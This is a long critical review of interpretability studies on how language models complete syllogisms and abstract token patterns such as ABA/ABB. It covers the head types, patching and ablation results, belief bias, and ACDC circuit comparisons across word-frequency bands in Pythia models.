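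The order of the terms may explain why the lowest scores are far below chance. Camestres has the form "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are". The first premise creates the early bias towards B. But C comes before the second B, and a head at C can't attend to a later token, so head 11.10 can't act there as it does in Barbara. All four forms with this arrangement (Camestres, Cesare, Baroco and Festino) scored 24% or less, which fits the proposed mechanism well.

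Dimaris fits less well. In "All B are A. Some C are B. Therefore, some A are", C also comes before the second B, yet the form passes all three tests. The first premise doesn't contain "A are B", so there may be little early bias to correct. Even so, the same heads can't be working exactly as they do in Barbara, and they could be reading the first B instead.

None of the 15 forms tests whether the circuit follows logic. In all of them, A and B each occur twice before the blank and C occurs once, so a rule that outputs the only unrepeated term would always be right. The indirect-object circuit similarly outputs the name that occurs once. Invalid arguments would distinguish this rule from logic. From "Some A are B. Some B are C", nothing follows about whether any A are C, but a circuit that suppresses the repeated middle term would still favour C. *On the generalization of language models from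 in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) makes a similar point about models trained on syllogisms. After "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may predict "All X include Z" from association alone, and the same association would mislead it if "all" became "some". Kim and colleagues do not claim that the circuit contains general logical rules.

The other GPT-2 sizes showed similar suppression, although term information flowed in the reverse direction in the smallest, which did the task poorly. The largest was less accurate with letters and more accurate with words, and more of its heads seemed to contribute. Kim and colleagues suspect that world knowledge has more influence as models grow. They found compatible patterns in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, but erratic ones in the two smallest Pythia models. In Qwen2.5, the suppression head worked at the last token instead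 of at C. A version of GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned on argumentative texts looked almost the same as the original, which suggests that the circuit comes from the original training.

These comparisons are looser than the analysis of GPT-2 Medium. The researchers chose each model's suppression head by hand, according to its patching score and position. Similar patching patterns show that suppression of B is common, but they don't show that the rest of the circuit is the same.

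### A contaminated circuit or a circuit for letters?

Kim and colleagues think the results for letters and words differ because the model has an abstract circuit, which letters reveal cleanly and words disturb. Another possible explanation is that they found a circuit for letters and similar symbols, and that word syllogisms use some of its heads together with others. The first explanation has become the usual one. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the circuit as susceptible to contamination by belief biases in additional heads, and *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes content-independent mechanisms entangled with world knowledge.

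Letters have their own statistical patterns in training text, which the first reading overlooks when it treats them as words without meaning. A model's training data will have included "All A are B" in logic textbooks, and single capitals in lists, algebra and exam answers. Using each triple of letters in six orders removes the advantage of alphabetical order, but the format is still familiar to the model.

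Accuracy figures are mixed on whether letters are a neutral midpoint. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism*, gave models multiple-choice syllogisms written with letters, with statements that fit common beliefs, and with statements that conflict with them. If letters only removed the influence of belief, one would expect accuracy on them to fall between the other two. The results in English were as follows:

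| Model | Letters | Fits beliefs | Conflicts with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 72.5% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 65% | 62.5% | 35% |
| Swallow-13B | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Swallow-70B | 45% | 80% | 35% |

As expected, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-13B and Swallow-70B did best on statements that fit beliefs, worse on letters, and worst on statements that conflict with beliefs. (The Swallow models are versions of Llama-2 with further training on Japanese.) Swallow-13B did equally well on letters and on statements that conflict with beliefs. GPT-4 did slightly worse on letters than on such statements, and Llama-2-70B did slightly better on letters than on statements that fit beliefs. There were only 20 letter problems, so these small gaps mean little, and the models date from around 2023. At most, the exceptions suggest that letters can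 be easy or hard for reasons unrelated to belief.

Three experiments could help decide between the two readings:

- **Invented words.** The existing tests go straight from symbols to meaningful words, so they change two things at once. An invented word looks like a word but brings no beliefs with it. If the isolated circuit handled invented words as well as letters, contamination would be the better explanation for its failure on false premises. Most invented words are several tokens long, so the researcher would need to match the prompts carefully.
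- **A new search.** Kim and colleagues found a noisier pattern when they looked for mover heads on words. A full search that started from words would show whether the model uses the letter circuit plus some extra heads, or a largely different set.
- **A transplant.** A researcher could take the outputs of the four induction heads from a letter syllogism and insert them into a word prompt whose middle term no longer repeats. If head 11.10 then suppressed the word in B's place, letters and words would share the signal that marks a repeat.

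Until someone runs such tests, the evidence supports only the claim that GPT-2 Medium has a circuit that completes certain valid syllogisms written in symbols, and that the same heads contribute when the terms are words. The failure on false premises is evidence against the stronger claim that this circuit is the model's general mechanism, with bias added to it.

### Where belief bias might come from

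Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. It is well documented in people, and *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports significant belief bias in most of the language models tested. Most studies of the bias's sources inside the model differ from Kim and colleagues' work in that they give the model a complete argument and ask whether it is valid.

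Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found a strong bias in Qwen2.5-32B when it answered without reasoning step by step:

| Accuracy on | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid arguments | 68% | 98% |

To look for the cause, they averaged the model's activations over the arguments it called valid and subtracted the average over those it called invalid, which gave a direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model called true or false. In the late layers, where these directions could change the answer, the two were similar, with average cosine similarities of about 0.5 to 0.6 in the two main models. Two control directions, for harmlessness and for category relations between words,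 had cosine similarities with the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13.

The overlap also affects the model's answers. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction reversed many judgements about validity, and doing the same with the validity direction reversed judgements about truth. Across models and prompts, belief bias was stronger when the two directions were more closely aligned. If a model represents "this follows" and "this is true" similarly, a believable conclusion could push it towards "valid" even if it tracks the terms correctly.

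Alignment can't be the whole explanation, though. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-32B's bias score (the average of the two gaps in the table) from 0.35 to 0.10. Across all the models, it reduced the bias without significantly changing the alignment, which Bertolazzi and colleagues do not explain. The directions also come from the last token before the answer, so part of their similarity may reflect the related meanings of the answers "valid" and "true".

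Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from the training data, because most valid arguments that people write have true premises. Training would then do little to separate the two properties in a model. They did not test this, but one could train models on different proportions of valid arguments with false premises and measure the overlap in each.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used probes to find where models represent the two properties. Both were easiest to read in the third quarter of the layers. They then added a vector there, computed from the difference between activations on correct answers and on biased ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy from 78% to 85% and cut the gap due to content from 31 points to 14. Without examples in the prompt, no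 fixed strength of the vector helped Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B. Adjusting the vector to each prompt reduced the bias in models that hadn't responded to a fixed vector.

Both studies intervene on the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many heads. They show that plausibility can influence judgements of validity late in the model, but they don't identify the extra heads that Kim and colleagues proposed.

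Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, come closest to addressing the question about letters and words. They paired each word syllogism with a version in letters, and trained small networks to turn activations from the word version into activations like those from letter versions the model had judged correctly. They then blended the predicted activations into the model while it processed the word version. Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap between problems where logic and belief agree and problems where they conflict. Averaged over six models, it rose from 58% to 97% in English. Although they trained the networks only on English, the score also rose in other languages, from 48% to 86% in six widely used ones and from 52% to 68% in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

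This shows that activations from letter syllogisms are useful for correcting answers about words, as one would expect if the model represented logical form similarly for both. But the training also taught the networks to separate valid arguments from invalid ones. A network could learn which of the 24 forms in the data are valid and then supply the activation of a typical valid or invalid letter syllogism. This would work only if the word activations contained the argument's form, but the model could still use different circuits for letters and words. The researchers balanced their training and test data by validity, not by form. Testing the networks on forms left out of training would show whether they learned a general correspondence between words and letters or only the forms they had seen.

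## Abstract patterns built from arbitrary tokens

The letters in a syllogism can stand for any term, but letters used that way often appear in a model's training text. In a simpler task, researchers fill every position with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Each prompt contains a few groups of three tokens that all follow the pattern ABA or all follow ABB, then the first two tokens of another group, which the model has to complete. The group "ks ixe" should end in "ks" after "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and in "ixe" after "iac ilege ilege" and "ptest yi yi".

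Word associations don't help with unrelated fragments like these, and an ordinary induction head can't find the answer either, because the groups share no tokens.

The task comes from research on infants. In 1999, psychologists played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up sentences that all followed one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and then tested them on new words. Nearly all the infants listened longer to sentences that broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than to those that kept it ("wo fe wo"). Since every test word was new, the infants could not have relied on which word usually follows which. In *Dog is a dog is a dog*, Saffran, Pollak and colleagues (2006) found that infants of the same age also generalise such patterns when the elements are pictures of dogs and cats.

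### Three proposed types of head

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Yukang Yang and colleagues, examines how Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, does the task. With two complete groups as examples, the model was right on 95% of prompts. The paper proposes that it works in three stages:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the third token of each example with the first two. They record whether it repeats the A or the B.
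2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, collect these roles at the end of the prompt and predict the role of the next token.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the token with that role in the unfinished group and copy it.

This account makes a stronger claim than the usual one about induction heads. Induction heads can pass the "same attention" test but must fail the "same output" test, whereas the first two types of head here should write the same output whatever the tokens are. Only the retrieval heads' output should depend on the particular token.

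### Changing the rule or the tokens

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts. The rows below use their tokens.

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished group | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Rule changed (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Tokens exchanged (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

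The first pair is the original and the prompt with the changed rule. In both, the examples end in "iac" and "ptest", and the right answer is "ks". But "iac" has role A in the original and role B in the other prompt. If a head's output carries only the token "iac" or the answer "ks", patching it into the original should change nothing. If it carries "role B", the model should complete the original with the token in that role, which is "ixe". Neither prompt has "ixe" as its answer, so the patch can't produce it by transferring an answer.

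The second pair consists of the original prompt and a version with its last two tokens swapped, which leaves the rule unchanged. A head that carries "role A" has the same information in both prompts, so patching it should have no effect. Patching a head that carries the answer itself should make the model output "ixe".

Both patches should therefore favour "ixe", for different reasons. The mediation score measures how far a patch moves the model in that direction:

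s = [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] after the patch − [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] before it

If the logit for "ixe" starts 4 below the logit for "ks" and ends 3.2 below it (invented numbers), the score is 0.8. The model still outputs "ks", so a positive score shows a shift toward "ixe" but not necessarily a changed output.

The two pairs revealed different heads, depending on where the researchers applied the patch:

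| Type of head | Pair with an effect | Position of the patch | Where the head attends from that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | rule changed | third token of each example | the earlier copy of that token |
| Symbolic induction | rule changed | end of the prompt | the third tokens of the examples |
| Retrieval | tokens exchanged | end of the prompt | the answer in the unfinished group |

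The scores for the three types were largely unrelated across the model's heads, so a symbolic induction head usually had little effect when the researchers exchanged the tokens. This comes close to passing the "harmless patch" test, although the researchers only swapped two tokens in one group and didn't bring in new ones.

The first version of the paper based the mediation scores on 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The model has 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64), so some would score well on so few prompts by chance. The extended version used 200 prompts and a permutation test. In each of 5,000 rounds, the researchers randomly swapped or kept each prompt's values from before and after the patch. They accepted a head's score only if chance would produce a score that high anywhere in the model less than 5% of the time.

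Selecting correct answers also means that the scores describe only how the model succeeds. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the heads' outputs on prompts the model answered correctly and incorrectly. The outputs reflected the roles less clearly when the model was wrong, especially for symbolic induction heads. But the difference was modest, so unclear roles can't easily explain every mistake.

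### What the ablations add

The researchers then ablated the heads of each type, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the probability of the right answer. This probability quickly fell to zero for all three types. In two controls, they instead ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers or heads chosen at random. Both controls required ablating almost all the heads in the model to cause a similar drop.

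The first control is a weak comparison because it ablates the highest-scoring heads last. The random control avoids this problem but doesn't match the heads by layer. Together, the two controls provide good evidence that the model depends on the high-scoring heads. They don't show that these heads are specific to abstract patterns, because the ablations used only ABA and ABB prompts.

### Induction heads or function vectors?

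The standard test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens, mostly doesn't select symbolic induction heads, even though the two kinds sound similar, with roles in place of tokens. Across all heads, the correlation between the mediation score and the prefix-matching score was 0.11 (0.13 in the first version). Yang and colleagues conclude that the two groups are disjoint, but a correlation over thousands of heads is weak evidence for this because a few heads could still rank high on both scores.

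Symbolic induction heads work on random tokens. They probably score low because a model can continue a repeated sequence by matching tokens, without tracking roles. The test misses concept induction heads for a different reason, which is that random sequences give them nothing to copy.

The correlation with function vector heads was much higher, at 0.86 (0.82 in the first version). To score each head, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt showed no consistent rule. They then inserted the head's average output from intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. A head scores well if its output conveys the task to the model.

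*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* accordingly treats "symbolic induction heads" as another name for function vector heads. But both scores came from ABA and ABB prompts, with the patch at the same position, so a head that carries the rule should score high on both. The high correlation doesn't establish that the same heads would also carry other tasks, such as translation.

Function vector scores also depend on token position. At the third token of each example, they correlated with the symbol abstraction scores (0.47) but hardly at all with the symbolic induction scores (0.06). Yang and colleagues suggest that the abstraction heads first identify the rule within each example, and the symbolic induction heads then combine the results.

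### Traces of the tokens

If the first two types of head ignored the tokens completely, their outputs would be identical whenever the roles were the same. To check this, the researchers made four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, so that the same token appeared in different roles and different tokens appeared in the same role. They measured how similar a head's outputs were for each pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with two predictions, one assuming that outputs depend only on the role and the other that they depend only on the token.

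| Type of head | Correlation with the role prediction | Correlation with the token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The roles clearly matter more for the first two types. But their outputs were more alike when the tokens matched, so they don't strictly pass the "same output" test. The similarities for symbolic induction heads show this too, despite the low correlation in the table.

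Part of the heads' output may still be independent of the specific tokens. The researchers trained a linear probe to tell the roles apart on one set of tokens and tested it on prompts with entirely different ones. It was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, so the outputs contain the role in a form that carries over to new tokens.

But the probe only shows that this information is available. The patching experiments replaced a head's whole output, including the traces of the tokens, so they don't show which part the later layers use. One could test this by patching only the directions that the probe reads, and then only the rest. If patching the rest had no effect, the traces would not matter. If it had an effect, the traces might help explain why models reason differently about different content, as Yang and colleagues suggested in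 the first version.

### Roles and places

In both ABA and ABB patterns, the first token has role A and the second has role B. A head that seems to represent "role B" might therefore represent "second place in the group" instead. In an ABB prompt, either representation would make the model complete "ks ixe" with "ixe".

Yang and colleagues used groups of four tokens, such as AABA and ABCB, to test what symbolic induction heads match on. An ordinary induction head matches on the previous token, so a symbolic one might match on the previous token's role, or instead on position within the group. The heads' queries fitted position better (a correlation of 0.63) than the previous token's role (0.33), and the difference was larger for their keys (0.73 against 0.29).

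These heads thus seem to attend largely based on position. This is still independent of the tokens, but it is less abstract than "induction over symbols" suggests. In the indirect-object circuit, too, the position of the repeated name had more influence than the name itself. The longer groups tested only the queries and keys, so it remains unclear whether the heads' output encodes a role or a position.

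### The same stages with different heads

The three stages also appeared in two tasks where the tokens are related. In one, the model had to continue changes to letter strings, such as "i j k" becoming "i j l". In the other, it completed pairs of synonyms ("lazy" and "idle") or antonyms ("energetic" and "idle"). As in the first task, the researchers could keep the answer the same while changing the relation.

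The individual heads generalized less well across tasks. The scores of symbolic induction heads on ABA and ABB prompts had a correlation of 0.54. For synonyms and antonyms, the correlation was −0.63, so heads that mattered more for one relation tended to matter less for the other. Changing the tokens within ABA may leave the circuit largely intact, but changing the relation between words does not. The three-stage description applies to more tasks than any particular set of heads has been shown to.

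Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were all nearly perfect with ten examples, and all had the three types of heads in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly, and the researchers found very few symbol abstraction heads in them for the ABA pattern and none for ABB. GPT-2 small does have induction heads that match random tokens, so matching arbitrary tokens isn't enough for this task.

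### Training models on the task

The differences between models could come from their size or their training data. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Härmä, 2025) found that even a two-layer model could learn such patterns when trained on them. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) varied the training data to see when a model learns the roles rather than a shortcut.

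The experiment used models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained from scratch. Each prompt contained one complete group of tokens, such as "tok13 tok49 tok49", followed by an unfinished one, such as "tok7 tok22", which should end in another "tok22". Patching between prompts with different rules revealed three symbol abstraction heads in an early layer. No symbolic induction or retrieval heads were found. Instead, the model gradually transformed the vector at the last position until it could output the right token. Information about the tokens' roles was readable at that position in the first five layers, and information about the answer in the last five. The experiment therefore reproduces only the first of the three stages found in Llama.

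Their main measure is an intervention at the third token of the example, where the two rules first differ. For an ABA prompt, they changed the vector z at that position after every layer:

z ← z − (average vector on ABA prompts) + (average vector on ABB prompts)

For an ABB prompt, they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer the opposite rule requires. Because the averages cover many tokens, a high flip rate means the model represents the rule in much the same way for all of them.

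Adding an average difference may activate normally inactive pathways, as in Grant and colleagues' example. Li and Webb also add a difference after every layer, and since each layer passes its result to the next, the changes may add up to more than any real prompt would produce. A flip rate near zero could also occur because the model represents the rule differently for each token, or somewhere other than the third position.

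### Right answers from a small vocabulary

Models with small vocabularies learned the task without showing the expected effect. Li and Webb measured the flip rate when each model first reached 95% accuracy. The last column below is calculated from the size of the training set, 2 million prompts.

| Tokens in the vocabulary | Flip rate | Average appearances of each possible example in the training set |
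|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | about 400 |
| 100 | 5% | about 100 |
| 500 | close to 100% | about 4 |
| 10,000 | close to 100% | about 0.01 |

Li and Webb describe the early solution in the small-vocabulary models as statistical but do not work out how it operates. The last column suggests that these models may have memorized individual examples. With 50 tokens, only 4,900 examples are possible (50 × 49 pairs of tokens, times two rules). A model could learn each one separately, such as that "tok13 tok49 tok49" calls for the second token, without learning to compare tokens in general. A test prompt could be new as a whole and still begin with an example that the model had seen hundreds of times.

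High accuracy on ordinary test prompts is hard to interpret. The model passes the "matching answer" test for any replacement within its 50 tokens, but it may do so by treating each pair of tokens as a special case. Finding out requires testing it on unfamiliar pairs or examining its internals.

The early solution was also temporary. When Li and Webb kept training long after accuracy levelled off, the flip rate of the small-vocabulary models rose sharply. With 50 tokens, this happened after about 6.5 times as many steps as the model needed to reach 95% accuracy. A much smaller two-layer model took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Two models with the same accuracy and training data can therefore differ in whether they use a general representation of the rule.

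More varied rules had a similar effect to a larger vocabulary. With 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% for the usual two rules and 95% for ten rules, such as ABABA and ABCBA. This comparison changes more than the number of rules, though. The ten rules produce sequences of five tokens instead of three, and some use three different tokens, so any particular example is much rarer.

### Tokens that give away their role

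In the next experiment, Li and Webb gave the models an obvious shortcut. They restricted some tokens during training, half to role A and half to role B. When they restricted every token, the model could infer the rule from the third token alone, without checking which earlier token it repeated.

Accuracy on ordinary tests stayed near 100% whatever share of the tokens was restricted, but the flip rate fell from 98% with no restricted tokens to almost zero when all were restricted. The ordinary tests could not have revealed this change because they kept the pairings between tokens and roles from training, so a model that followed the pattern would give the same answers as one that recognised the tokens.

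The natural remedy is to reverse the pairings, so that tokens seen only in role A now appear in role B, and vice versa. A model that has learned the pattern should still do well. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the reversal exposed the shortcut, since models trained without restricted tokens did well and models trained with all tokens restricted failed. Models with larger vocabularies, however, did well on the reversed prompts at every level of restriction.

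The flip rates make it doubtful that the large-vocabulary models had learned the pattern. The starting value of 98% probably comes from a larger vocabulary, since unrestricted models with 100 tokens had reached only 5% at the same stage of training. If so, some models passed the reversed test even though the intervention found almost no general representation of the rule. Li and Webb do not report this conflict directly, so it is an inference from their separate results.

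A reversed test can miss a shortcut for a simple reason. Imagine that in training, fruits appear only in role A and tools only in role B. Two shortcuts would then work equally well:

- **By place:** if the example ends in a fruit, choose the first token of the unfinished group, and if it ends in a tool, choose the second.
- **By type:** choose whichever token is of the same type as the end of the example.

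| Prompt | Right answer | Shortcut by place | Shortcut by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: apple hammer apple, pear saw | pear | pear | pear |
| Reversed: hammer apple hammer, saw pear | saw | pear | saw |

The shortcut by place fails when the roles are reversed, but the shortcut by type still works, because the reversal changes the example and the unfinished group in the same way. A model that used the shortcut by type would pass without checking whether "hammer" had occurred before. It would fail on a prompt such as "apple pear apple, plum fig", where both tokens in the unfinished group are fruits.

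The same shortcut could also produce a flip rate near zero. For the restricted models, Li and Webb took the average vectors from prompts with the training roles and applied them to reversed prompts. In training, ABB examples ended in a tool, so the intervention would push the third token towards "tool". The third token of the reversed prompt "hammer apple hammer" is already a tool, so the answer would stay the same. Nobody has tested whether the large-vocabulary models work this way.

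The shortcut by place explains the small-vocabulary models less well. A model using it would answer "pear" to the reversed prompt even without an intervention, and this would count as a flip because "pear" is the answer under the opposite rule. But with 100 tokens, both the flip rate and the accuracy on reversed prompts fell as Li and Webb restricted more of the vocabulary. Some of these models may have given answers that fitted neither rule.

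### A network without attention

Li and Webb removed, one at a time, transformer features that they expected to help with abstract patterns. The flip rate remained 100% when each position had its own MLP weights, and also when queries, keys and values shared weights. It was still about 90% when a small network replaced the usual comparison between queries and keys.

They also trained a plain MLP, which has no attention heads and receives the whole prompt as one long vector. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task. Restricting the tokens reduced its flip rate in the same way, and on reversed prompts it failed with a small vocabulary but not with a large one. A high flip rate is therefore no evidence that a model contains symbol abstraction heads. In the transformer, the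 evidence for them comes from patching individual heads and examining where they attend.

The intervention is also less specific in the MLP. The MLP has no separate vector for each position, so Li and Webb added the average difference to its entire hidden state. This could change a signal about the rule, but it could equally change a later signal to output the first or second token of the unfinished group. They leave open how the MLP carries out the task.

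## Circuits found with rare tokens and with common tokens

Some of Li and Webb's models gave right answers while still depending on particular tokens, so right answers alone don't show that a model ignores content. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that a model processes rare and common words differently because a search finds a different circuit for each. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits can differ in this way and still do nearly the same job, a mismatch they call "phantom specialization".

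### One copying task, four levels of frequency

The task follows the pattern A B C D … A B C, where the model has to predict D. Each prompt has 21 tokens: five random ones, the target, ten unrelated ones, and the first five again.

The researchers varied how common the tokens were. They counted how often each token appears in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and sorted words into four bands by frequency. Each prompt used tokens from a single band, except in a control condition that drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

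Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase, single-token words and matched the bands for word length. This left 703 words per band. The circuit sizes in the table are averages over three searches.

| Tokens | Occurrences per million training tokens | Accuracy, Pythia-70M | Accuracy, Pythia-1.4B | Connections in circuit, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
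| Low band | 1.3–4.5 | 30.1% | 95.9% | 2,567 |
| Medium band | 4.5–15 | 40.0% | 97.0% | 2,485 |
| High band | 15–54 | 50.2% | 99.0% | 2,155 |
| Very high band | 54–186 | 67.0% | 99.4% | 2,024 |
| Control | mixed | 59.6% | 98.4% | 2,153 |

### How ACDC finds a circuit

ACDC is an algorithm that automates the search for a circuit. It treats the model as a graph, with a connection from each attention head or MLP to every later component that reads its output. Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 such connections. The search works as follows:

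1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted copy in which other random tokens from the same band replace the second A B C, so that nothing points to D.
2. Starting near the output, replace what one connection carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
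4. Repeat for the next connection, with all earlier removals still in place.

Each decision ACDC makes depends on the ones before it. Suppose two routes carry the same information and either is enough. ACDC can remove the first with little effect on the output, but must then keep the second. If the effect of removing the first route is just below the threshold on one set of prompts and just above it on another, the two searches will produce different circuits, even though the model works the same way on both sets.

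The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched each model three times in each of the five conditions, drawing new tokens each time, which gave 75 circuits. They chose each model's threshold on the control condition and used it for every band.

### Differences in structure

To compare two circuits, the researchers divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. They also tested each circuit on prompts from its own condition and from the other four.

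| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. In the four larger models, circuits from the low band were also larger than those from the high bands, but the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One might conclude from these results alone that the model needs extra components for rare words.

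But the overlap is also low between circuits found with tokens from the same frequency band. In Pythia-1.4B, it was only 0.385, and using different bands lowered it by 0.019. Most of the variation therefore comes from repeating the search with new tokens, whatever their frequency.

### Circuits tested on other bands

On average, accuracy was only one to three percentage points lower on other conditions, but the loss was larger when circuits found with common words were tested on rarer ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the low and medium bands averaged about 83% on their own bands, while circuits from the high and very high bands scored only 71.7% there. On the common words, the low and medium circuits scored 92.1%, compared with about 91% for the circuits found with those words.

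Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. If so, rare words may need connections that ACDC removes when run on common words, rather than a separate mechanism. One could check this by lowering the threshold for common words until the circuits were equally large, then testing the common-word circuits on rare words.

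The researchers also separated a core, consisting of the connections found in all five conditions, from each circuit's "band-specific" connections. They added the band-specific connections to the core and measured

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on other conditions / gain on own condition

In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone was 12.4% accurate. The added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the other conditions, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only one point. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70M.

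It is not entirely clear which connections the researchers added in this test. They define band-specific connections as those found in only one condition, and report that these contribute almost nothing. But in all five models, the gain on the circuit's own condition equals the whole difference between the core and the full circuit. The researchers therefore seem to have added everything outside the core, including connections shared by two, three or four conditions. If so, the test shows that whole circuits carry over between bands on average, but not that the connections unique to one band are useful in others.

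The strict core is incomplete because it excludes any connection that the searches missed in even one condition. A looser core, made up of connections found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in the models above 70M. The strict core already contained many of the heads expected for this task. In Pythia-1.4B, it included all 25 heads that attended from the last position to the target as an induction head would.

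### Exchanging activations between bands

In the next experiment, which did not depend on the circuits ACDC had found, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. If the model then predicts the first prompt's target, the later layers can use activations from either band. The models above 70M predicted that target at least 94% of the time, and the success rates for exchanges within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 points.

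These figures come from the layer where the exchange worked best. In the three smallest models, this was the last layer, where replacing the vector comes close to replacing the answer. The experiment shows that the model represents the answer in a compatible form for rare and common words, but gives less evidence about how the model finds the answer.

### The remaining advantage on a circuit's own band

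Circuits had an average advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on the condition used to find them, and this was statistically significant in all five models. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Even this estimate of the test's sensitivity treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they share circuits and data.

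Bayat Makou and colleagues think the advantage is a product of resampling ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in the three largest models, which left almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, but in the three largest it was larger than under resampling, at about 5 to 7 points. In discussing another task, the researchers point out that a result can be significant under one method and not under another without the two results conflicting. A small, real dependence on frequency is therefore still possible.

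### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A researcher testing a circuit has to decide what to do with connections that start from a component in the circuit but were left out by the search. Suppose heads B, C and D all receive the output of head A, and the search kept only the connection from A to B.

| Evaluation | B receives | C and D receive |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-level | A's output on the original prompt | A's output on the corrupted prompt |
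| Source-level | A's output on the original prompt | A's output on the original prompt |

If the task also needs the connection from A to C, performance will drop in the edge-level test but not in the source-level test. This is because the source-level test restores that connection even though the researcher did not find it.

In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core had an accuracy of 12.4% at the edge level and 97.4% at the source level. This inflation of 85 percentage points was the largest in the study, and the smallest was 22 points, in Pythia-70M. Both figures describe the incomplete core. The full circuits for Pythia-1.4B already averaged 87.9% at the edge level, so a source-level test could raise their accuracy by at most about 12 points.

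According to the researchers, most circuit studies evaluate at the source level. Source-level scores aren't always higher, since Miller and colleagues found they were lower for the indirect-object circuit. But a source-level test can't distinguish between two circuits that use the same components with different connections.

### A control with two known mechanisms

The similar accuracies across bands would mean little if the method couldn't detect different mechanisms. To check whether it could, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under the first rule, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of a token and copy the one after it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table it had memorised during training.

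Seven models learned both rules. Before running ACDC, the researchers ablated either the attention heads or the MLPs in the last three of the four layers. In one model, ablating the heads reduced accuracy on copying from 100% to zero and left the memorised answers intact. Ablating the MLPs reduced accuracy on the memorised answers to 20%, while copying stayed at 99%. The researchers used only the six models that showed this kind of separation.

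The circuits ACDC found for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, while those for different rules overlapped by only 0.211. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so adding the connections for one rule did not help with the other.

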